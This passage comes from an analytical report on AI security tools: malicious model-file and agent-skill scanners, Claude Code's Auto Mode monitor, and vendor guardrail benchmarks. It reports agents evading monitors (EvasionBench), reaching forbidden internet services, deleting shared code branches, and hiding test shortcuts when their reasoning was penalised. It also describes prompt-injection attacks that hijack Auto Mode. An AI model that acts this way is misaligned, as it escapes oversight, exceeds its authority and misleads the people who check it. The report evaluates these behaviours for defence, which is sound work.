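| ModelScan (Protect AI) | 89.3% | 6.3% | 91.6% | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 94.0% | 6.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 1.7% |
| Fickling | 2.4% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| ModelAudit | 97.6% | 36.1% | – | – | – |

ModelScan is Protect AI's free scanner, so its results may not apply to Guardian. Its 91.6% detection rate also overstates the protection for a user who loads every file ModelScan doesn't flag. The totals imply that the scanner missed 7 of the 92 malicious files and failed to read another 9, so this user would have loaded 16 of them, or 17%.

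The two tests gave very different results for Fickling, although they share 83 malicious files. Fickling caught 33 of 41 malicious models in another part of Ali and Case's study, so its 2.4% probably reflects how they ran the program or counted files it couldn't read. The tests also differ on PickleScan's false alarms. Ali and Case counted 16 of the roughly 250 shared harmless files as flagged, while the totals in *DITTO* imply about 95. PickleScan warns about unfamiliar functions as well as known dangerous ones, and the two teams may have counted different warnings.

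Both teams had also built their own scanners. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, uses a language model to assess how a file uses each risky function. It detected all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers switched to a different language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. Ali and Case's scanner runs each file on an isolated computer and monitors what happens. It raised no false alarms but detected only 47 of the 84 malicious files.

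Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. It is debatable whether a scanner should flag these harmless files, as it was for the browser toolbars in the Montreal antivirus trial. Someone who downloads a model would probably want to know that it contains a stranger's code, even if that code is harmless.

The 41 malicious models from Hugging Face are a more realistic test, since nobody had collected them for a benchmark. ModelScan flagged 12 of them, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Ali and Case's own scanner had found all 41 in the first place, so its perfect score is uninformative. Hugging Face's use of PickleScan would have been a poor reason to expect it to catch more attacks than ModelAudit. But ModelAudit had flagged nearly six times as many harmless files in the earlier test, so a company with few people to check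 alarms might still prefer PickleScan.

Either would produce mostly false alarms. Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 models. Of the 565 models that at least one scanner flagged, only 8 were malicious. Their own scanner found 5 of those 8.

A user can also restrict what a file may do. Since January 2025, PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, has by default blocked pickle files that call functions outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues found that this restriction blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. The developers of flair, a text-processing library built on PyTorch, turned the restriction off so that their models would load. People who use flair may therefore lack this protection even if they have the latest PyTorch.

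### What opposite verdicts imply

Suppose two scanners check the same 1,000 files and give opposite verdicts on 100 of them. If both are judging whether a file is dangerous, exactly one is wrong about each of those 100 files, so they make at least 100 errors between them and one of them makes at least 50. Both could also be wrong about some of the other 900 files. This is true even if each has a million customers, and their sales don't show which one is wrong about the files they disagree on.

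Add-ons for AI agents are a large real-world example. One type is a skill, a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a task such as summarising email. Companies also sell scanners for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. The directory Agent Security Index lists 17 products for securing these servers. But the best comparisons of scanners in 2026 used skills, because several scanners had checked the same public collections.

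Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

The five scanners would have made the fewest possible errors if the majority were right every time. Even then, they would have made 10,538 errors (7.8% of all their verdicts), and only 741 of the 8,402 flagged skills would be dangerous.

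Popular skills received warnings almost as often as skills overall. In a larger set from Skills.sh, 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installations received a warning from at least one scanner, compared with 19% of all skills. The warnings could be correct or false alarms, so the figures don't show whether popular skills are safer.

Holzbauer and colleagues argued that most flags are false alarms because scanners check each skill without the project it belongs to. They took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, and used a language model to check whether each skill fitted its project's description and code. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. But a skill can fit its project and still be dangerous, and the model read only short extracts. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, as many as one in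 six of the flagged projects could still be harmful.

### Whether the scanners answer the same question

Two scanners can give opposite verdicts without either being wrong if they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public collection for the open-source agent OpenClaw. VirusTotal, which also featured in Imperva's antivirus study, flagged 7.7% of the skills. A scanner that searches for risky patterns in code and text flagged 6.6%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses what a skill tells an agent to do and what access it needs, flagged 48.7%. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases.

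One skill uses a user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's review passed it because it works as described. The score can be a fair warning about the access the skill needs, even if VirusTotal's finding of no malware is also correct.

Koc and colleagues also point to the 206 skills that ClawHub's review judged malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, which fits the idea that the two scanners detect different dangers. But the review is automated and uses the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's flags may have influenced its verdicts. The researchers also work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, so they have an interest in an explanation in which no scanner is at fault.

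Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. Two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided whether each needed a closer look by a person. The researchers used these decisions to estimate rates for the 276 skills from which they had drawn the sample:

| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Other skills that it flagged | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
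|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Code and text patterns | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

The test is somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, because a skill can need review for reasons other than malware. But it better reflects what ClawHub's users mostly want to know, which is whether they should install a skill. The human reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. The 276 skills all had files that the researchers could match exactly to an earlier archive, so the rates may differ for newer skills.

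Scanner makers also criticise one another. Snyk (2026) warned companies using Skill Defender, a ClawHub scanner, that their "safety net is full of holes". Snyk sells a competing scanner, so its claim needs testing, and it doesn't show that Snyk's product is better. In Holzbauer and colleagues' study, Snyk's scanner flagged 7.7% of the skills it checked on Skills.sh, while one from Cisco flagged 14.0%. We don't know which skills were dangerous, so we can't tell whether Snyk's scanner raised fewer false alarms or missed more dangerous skills.

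A scanner can become more accurate if its makers change what it checks for. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on instructions that weaken human oversight, such as telling an agent not to ask for permission. The best version scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 means a scanner finds every such instruction and raises no false alarms. The language model behind the scanners scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it directly about oversight instead of whether a skill (an agent add-on) was malicious. In most versions of the scanners, 23% to 29% of flags were for instructions that strengthened oversight, so a developer could get a warning for telling an agent to ask before deleting files.

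## Monitors of AI agents: Claude Code's Auto Mode

A scanner checks an add-on before anyone installs it, whereas a monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen, so only the monitor can stop an agent that does something dangerous with harmless add-ons. Auto Mode is a monitor in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it used to ask for the user's permission before doing either. Auto Mode replaces many of these requests with an automatic check.

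Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples based on the company's own incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto Mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

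The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

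The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither a persuasive agent nor text planted by an attacker could lead the classifier to approve a command. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions.

### The published error rates

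Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through about ten more of every 100 overeager actions. A company that wants users to keep a monitor on has a good reason to accept this tradeoff, because users notice needless blocks more readily than missed dangers, as they do with antivirus software.

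Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The company also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier might do worse on new ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

The number of blocks is much weaker evidence than these rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But if the false-positive rate at Gusto is also 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

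### Compared with a tired human

The best argument for Auto Mode is that it replaces users who hardly checked Claude Code's requests. They approved 93% of requests according to the March post, and 97% according to the August one. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more convincing. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Auto Mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

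Having a tired human check commands as well as Auto Mode would have added almost nothing. Only six testers rejected a command that Auto Mode allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers worked on a practice project, so a mistake would not have harmed anything of their own. People may be more careful with their employer's database, but they would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match Auto Mode.

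Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The safety system may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

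Many users had already given up on manual approval, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. For them, even an imperfect monitor is an improvement. But the March post describes Auto Mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

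### Adoption without a choice

Anthropic released Auto Mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and had made it available to all users by 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though users who had chosen a different setting kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

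A default, like a rule that makes firms buy a tool, adds the same users whether or not the tool works. Suppose 80% of users never look at the setting, and 30% of the rest would keep a good monitor while 10% would keep a useless one. Adoption is then 86% for a good monitor and 82% for a useless one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

A user's decision to switch Auto Mode off is now stronger evidence about the monitor than a decision to keep it on. In this example, 14% of users switch it off if the monitor is good and 18% if it is useless, a ratio of 0.78. It would also help to know which setting they chose instead. Someone who turns off all checks was probably annoyed by needless blocks, while someone who returns to manual approval may have seen the monitor miss something.

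The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic staff who told him that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company. But Auto Mode is the default there too, so this adds little evidence that it works.

The company's decision to set that default is better evidence, because Anthropic knew the error rates, kept a log of incidents, and had a lot to lose. In one case Anthropic describes, Auto Mode flagged commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Still, setting the default counts as one decision, no matter how many employees it covers.

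*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies that rely on Auto Mode. Garner Health's administrators made it the default for all 550 employees, so the 550 potential users Anthropic gained reflect only one new judgement of the product.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts supports

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code against prompt injections. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack could have stolen private data or money. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with a comparable monitor in the coding agent Codex.

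The true success rate can be above zero even if every observed attempt failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the true rate. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

But the ten runs of each scenario used the same attack, so they were not independent. A monitor that stops an attack once will probably stop it again. If repeating a scenario adds no information, the test has only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. The lower figure applies if Trajectory Labs reruns the same 72 attacks, but 4% is the safer bound for new attacks of the same kind.

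The test also shows little about the monitor itself. Without Auto Mode or any other added safeguard, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, if attempts are independent, 720 attempts would all fail about half the time even with a useless monitor. A perfect score is therefore at most about twice as likely with a working monitor as with a useless one, and the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to the attacks. The attacks may also have been easier to resist than those of a determined attacker, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Opus 4.7.

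Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were built to find weaknesses.

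### A working attack twelve days later

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (written as wunderwuzzi, 2026) that he could get Claude Code in Auto Mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts.

In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports three sets of five runs, with three, three and four successes. These samples are too small to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 90% one, but they are enough to rule out a very low rate for this attack. If the attack worked only 4% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a thousand.

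Both results can be accurate, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over many attacks and Rehberger measured an attack he had developed to work. Suppose 96 of every 100 attacks never succeed and the other four succeed 70% of the time. An attack picked at random then succeeds 2.8% of the time, which is below the 4% bound. But an attacker who has found one of the four can use only that one and succeed 70% of the time.

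The test may also have left out the kind of attack Rehberger used. In a post with the same title as Rehberger's, Willison agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. Neither statistical bound applies to attacks unlike those in the test.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger Auto Mode was working as designed. In Crosley's fuller account of the reply, Anthropic described Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. Users who need a firm barrier should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. Rehberger thought Anthropic's reply conflicted with the publicity for the 0.00% result. Crosley found the reply honest but argued that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

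The August post warned that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk". But a default also applies to people who never read the announcement, and they are the least likely to set up isolation.

Besides annoying the user, a false alarm can prevent Claude from stopping an attack. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

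### When a monitor goes quiet

If a monitor raises fewer alarms over time, the agent may have become safer or the monitor may be missing more. Google described an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The example concerned written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. Developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test without solving the problem.

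*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

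If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
| Shortcuts taken without mention | 112 | about 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Someone who tracked only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the number of suspicious words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

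Auto Mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so changes in that reasoning would not mislead it. But an agent can still find actions that a monitor fails to recognise. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an operation the monitor forbids. Given three tries per task, agents tried to get around the monitor in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%, although nobody had told them to.

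A monitor can also misclassify activity that it does record, as an incident at OpenAI shows. According to Crosley, a monitor there raised an alarm about twelve minutes after an agent reached an internet chatbot it was not supposed to contact. When OpenAI reviewed older records, it found other cases of outside access that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. The monitor had sometimes treated an agent's failure to get useful information as a sign that the agent had never reached the internet. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access even without an alarm.

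## How buyers evaluate AI safety tools before purchase

Anthropic could test its monitor on its own incidents before making it the default. A company that buys a guardrail, scanner or monitor has to judge it from outside, usually in several steps:

| Step | What the buyer sees | Who pays | What it can show about efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst report | Features, customer numbers, finances | The analyst's clients, and vendors that advertise their rank | Whether a feature exists |
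| Customer list and reviews | Names of buyers, satisfaction scores | Often the vendor | Whether customers find the tool tolerable |
| Benchmark | Scores on somebody else's test items | Often a vendor | Error rates on those items |
| Trial | Results on the buyer's own system | The buyer, often with the vendor's help | Error rates for that buyer, if the test is hard enough |
| Certificate | An auditor's opinion | The vendor | Usually how the vendor manages risk |
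| Contract | What the vendor will pay if the tool fails | The vendor, and buyers through the price | How much the vendor will bet on the tool |

### Analyst rankings

The German analyst firm KuppingerCole ranked nine vendors of security products for generative AI in December 2025. Its report, *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025), named seven of them leaders for their products, eight for innovation and five for their market position. All nine were leaders in at least one category, and none was in the lowest group, "Followers". The word "leader" on one of these vendors' websites therefore doesn't distinguish that vendor from the other eight.

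KuppingerCole's product ranking depends mainly on whether a product has the required features and how complete they are. Two guardrails could both get credit for detecting prompt injection even if one catches 60% of attacks and the other 95%. KuppingerCole bases its ratings on sources including a questionnaire, product documents, customers' feedback and its own consulting work. For another report in its *Leadership Compass* series, on managing employees' access rights, it invited each vendor to a 45-minute briefing with slides and a demonstration.

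The market ranking is based on customers, partners and financial health, and is part of the overall ranking. IBM became a market leader because it already sold other products to many large companies, although its product launched only in May 2025 and had few reported customers. Care also credited Microsoft with over 1.4 million security customers, a number that covers far more than its AI guardrails. A buyer who treats the ranking and the customer list as separate evidence is partly counting the same customers twice.

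Care's warnings are more useful than the rankings. He wrote that leaders in traditional security aren't necessarily effective here, and that most products do little to address sophisticated attacks, such as those spread over several steps. He also advised buyers to run their own trial.

Vendors must buy a licence to advertise their rank, according to KuppingerCole's *Leadership Compass Care Kit* (2025). Those with poor ranks have little reason to buy one, so the advertised ranks that buyers see are mostly good. Selling licences also gives KuppingerCole a financial reason to name many leaders, though this doesn't show that it has inflated any rating.

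Gartner, a larger analyst firm, bases its best-known rankings, the Magic Quadrants, on 15 criteria, four of which concern sales or marketing. Gartner's *FAQ* states that being a client doesn't affect a vendor's position in the rankings, and recommends using them only as a starting point.

In June 2026, Gartner named Palo Alto Networks the "Company to Beat" in AI security platforms. Palo Alto Networks (2026) quotes three reasons: its recent acquisitions, a large customer base it can sell more products to, and its success in combining earlier acquisitions into one platform. These are sensible reasons to expect high sales, but none of them concerns detection rates.

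### Reviews, votes and forecasts

More than half of the security chiefs in the Debate Security interviews relied on their peers' opinions. Many buyers now read such opinions on review sites, where the vendor often chooses the reviewers. On Gartner Peer Insights, some reviews come through links that vendors send to customers, and Gartner provides a $25 gift card for each of a vendor's first 50 approved reviews. Gartner's rules forbid vendors to reward only positive reviews, but vendors can still decide which customers to invite.

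Suppose 60% of a vendor's customers would give it five stars and the other 40% would give it three, for an average of 4.2. If the vendor invites reviews mostly from customers it gets on well with, and 90% of those invited would give five stars, the published average is 4.8, which is too high even though every review is honest.

Awards can be even weaker evidence that a tool works. In March 2026, IT Brand Pulse's *Protect AI Voted Market and Innovation Leader For AI Security Platforms* reported the results of a survey of brand perceptions. Palo Alto Networks had completed its purchase of Protect AI by December 2025.

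Forecasts of adoption need the same caution. In the subtitle of *AI Vendor Race*, a Gartner report, Lee (2026) predicts that AI guardrails "will protect 75% of new AI deal transactions". In the summary, Lee urges technology companies to build guardrails because they make buying easier and sales faster. A company that follows this advice adopts a guardrail to reassure its customers, and a useless one could reassure them as long as they don't test it. Care likewise found that regulation and data-protection rules drive spending by the main buyers, large firms in finance, healthcare and technology.

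### What an acquisition price measures

Larger companies bought many guardrail makers in 2025 and 2026. F5, which sells network equipment and security, announced in September 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI, and Check Point now sells Lakera Guard under its own name. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Guardrails AI, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. Of the 102 tools in the index's whole directory, 28 belong to an acquirer or a parent company.

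An acquirer pays for the profit it expects. Suppose a firewall company with 50,000 customers thinks it can sell a guardrail to 4% of them for $25,000 a year, which would bring in $50 million annually. If customers can't tell a detection rate of 85% from one of 95%, the better guardrail brings in no more money, so the acquirer has little reason to pay more for it. A larger sales force could raise the acquisition price more than better detection would.

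Care gives other reasons for these purchases: specialists are scarce, building a product takes years, and the start-ups have already won large customers. Adoption can therefore lead to an acquisition, which improves an analyst's ranking and so brings in more customers, without anyone having to measure how many attacks the product stops.

An acquirer can also learn things that ordinary customers can't, because it may inspect the software, run its own tests and see how many customers leave. Its purchase could therefore be good evidence, but it is still only one decision, and it isn't an endorsement of everything the start-up made. For example, developers stopped maintaining Protect AI's open-source LLM Guard in July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks bought the company.

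### Benchmarks from the companies they rank

In February 2025, the vendor Guardrails AI published the *AI Guardrails Index*, which covers more than 20 guardrails in six categories. *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) called the company's own product "a top performer across multiple benchmarks". In the jailbreak category, that product scored 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small general model from Anthropic, scored 0.8101.

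The gap is too small to be a reason to prefer either for accuracy, but the product was about 35 times as fast, which is an advantage for a chatbot. Guardrails AI describes the metric as "Max F1", which normally means testers tried many alarm thresholds on the test items and reported the best result. A customer has to choose a threshold before knowing which messages are harmful, so they will usually get a slightly worse result.

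DKnownAI Guard, from the Beijing company Caizhi Tech, came first in a 2026 test by its makers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, compared it with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera on 1,018 items from eight public datasets:

| Product | Harmful items detected, out of 852 | Harmless items allowed, out of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
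| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard's first place on harmless items depends on a single item. On harmful items, it leads Lakera by ten, which is within the range expected from chance if the two had been tested on separate samples.

The labels could have helped the company's product more than chance did. The original datasets marked every item as harmful, but the company's reviewers decided that 166 of them posed no real threat. If the same idea of harm had guided the product's design, the product would have an advantage even if the reviewers were scrupulous. Li and colleagues also used different settings for different products, counting any severity above zero as a block for Microsoft's but only high-confidence detections for Lakera's.

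GuardionAI's ModernGuard also came first in the company's own test. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* reports an F1 score of 86.3% for ModernGuard, twice that of the runner-up. ModernGuard also flagged 16.3% of harmless items, the highest rate among the four products with results. The table also lists Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, but without scores.

A vendor that chooses which tests to publish can report a win without having a better product. Suppose four equally good guardrails compete, so each has a 25% chance of coming first in any test. A vendor that runs five independent tests has a 76% chance of winning at least one. If its product were good enough to win half of all tests, that chance would be 97%. A win in one planned test would have a likelihood ratio of 2 (50% divided by 25%) in favor of the better product, but a win chosen from five has a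 ratio of only 1.27. None of these vendors is known to have done this, but their readers would have no way to tell.

Some vendor findings are credible because they don't depend on which product performs best. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested the guardrail of their employer, Enkrypt AI, alongside those of rivals such as Microsoft and Amazon. They concluded that stronger security often makes a system less usable, which is also true of web application firewalls.

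### Sponsors, partners and competitors

A benchmark company with no guardrail of its own to favour may still have partners that make them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a test "in partnership with NVIDIA" that included several NVIDIA models. Artificial Analysis said it did the analysis independently, and it published the instructions it gave each model, so others can check whether it treated the models alike.

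The choice of test items raises more doubt than the partnership does. All 7,232 prompts came from three public datasets released in 2023 and 2024, which any model maker could have used for training. Allen AI built one of those datasets and also makes WildGuard, one of the models tested. The three datasets count equally towards the average, although one has 5,083 prompts and another has 450. Artificial Analysis noted that no common standard exists for evaluating guardrail models.

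The AI consultancy ML6 wrote new test items. In June 2026, Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, reported a test of four guardrails on about 80,000 prompts in Dutch, of which 37% were harmful:

| Product | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.802 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.700 |
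| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.453 |

A test in Dutch is valuable to Dutch companies because a guardrail built for English can fail on Dutch text. For example, it may flag the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how". Cisco and Google detected nearly the same share of attacks, but Google flagged far more harmless prompts, and the difference is too large to be chance. Sendín's biography lists industry collaborations with several organisations, including Cisco, which is a reason to ask how ML6 wrote the prompts and configured the products.

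The F1 scores would change on a real service even if both error rates stayed the same. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful instead of 37 in 100, Cisco's precision would drop from about 85% to 1%, and its F1 score from 0.845 to about 0.019. Microsoft would also overtake Google, because Google's extra false alarms would matter more. Buyers should therefore ask for the false positive and false negative rates, then calculate precision and F1 using the share of harmful prompts in their own traffic.

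Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, compared the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (Unit 42 is the company's research team) used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before, with every filter on its strictest setting. The filters on incoming prompts gave these results:

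| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 stopped two more attacks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of which were about mathematics. Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, so it avoided attacking a particular rival, but customers of those platforms can't tell which result applies to them. The general finding that built-in guardrails vary and have gaps suits a company that sells additional protection.

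The filters on the models' replies stopped at most two of the 123 attacks on any platform. In many cases the model had already refused the request, so the filter had nothing to block. A guardrail's detection rate can therefore overstate how much protection it adds to a model that already refuses most attacks.

### One product, three detection rates

Three of these tests included Amazon's and Microsoft's guardrails, and the results hardly look like descriptions of the same products:

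| | Li and colleagues | Sendín | GuardionAI's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: harmful items detected | 87.2% | 32.7% | 5.7% |
| Amazon: harmless items flagged | 10.2% | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft: harmful items detected | 83.9% | 63.8% | 27.9% |
| Microsoft: harmless items flagged | 14.5% | 10.9% | 2.4% |

All three could be accurate. Li and colleagues included plainly hateful or violent requests and switched on filters for them, while Sendín used mostly prompt injections and similar attacks in Dutch, with settings at or near the default. GuardionAI's benchmark covers prompt injections in several languages. Which of the two products scores higher also changes between tests, so "Amazon's guardrail detects 87%" means little unless the test items and settings are described.

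Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* also conflicts with other tests. The consultancy ran the products in their default configuration and recommended Amazon's for blocking the most malicious prompts. The tools from Guardrails AI and NVIDIA flagged every prompt, and LLM Guard flagged none. Guardrails AI had ranked its own product first for jailbreaks, and LLM Guard had caught most disguised requests in BELLS. Wavestone's results probably reflect the default settings more than what the tools can do, but many customers may never change those settings.

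Mozilla.ai publishes software for running different guardrails. Its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same test set-up, including the same version of the dataset.

A shared laboratory test would help buyers, but the directories don't yet provide one. Agent Security Index checks its listings against vendors' websites, code pages or other public sources, so buyers can use them to confirm what a vendor offers, but not how well it works. On 20 November 2026, all 17 of its guardrails were still labelled "Lab: pending".

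### Trials that the vendor helps to design

About 80% of sales to large companies follow a trial, according to Care, and buying a broad product typically takes 8 to 16 months. A trial may show only that the product connects to the buyer's systems and blocks a few obvious attacks, even though that schedule would leave plenty of time for a serious test.

Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* reports that vendors commonly claim to detect 95% to 98% of attacks, based on public datasets full of well-known tricks. Vendors invite customers to try their own attacks, but many customers don't know how to write realistic ones, so they ask the vendor how to test its product. Mindgard compares the result to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker optimised its cars for the test.

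Mindgard sells security testing and recommends that buyers hire independent testers, so it benefits if buyers distrust vendors' numbers. The customers who told Mindgard that their guardrails were disappointing may also be unusual, since satisfied customers have less reason to contact a testing company. Mindgard's account of how trials go wrong is still plausible, and buyers can check it by asking who wrote the test items.

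The company also states that it has yet to see a guardrail that an adaptive tester couldn't bypass. This is compatible with a high detection rate. If a guardrail stops each attempt with a probability of 97%, and attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts gets through about 95% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. For a company facing a persistent attacker, whether testers always get past a guardrail matters more than its detection rate.

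### Certificates and public guidance

The certificates vendors show buyers mostly cover the vendor rather than its tool. A guardrail maker could earn a good SOC 2 report even if its guardrail misses most attacks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Neither requires a guardrail to meet a minimum detection rate.

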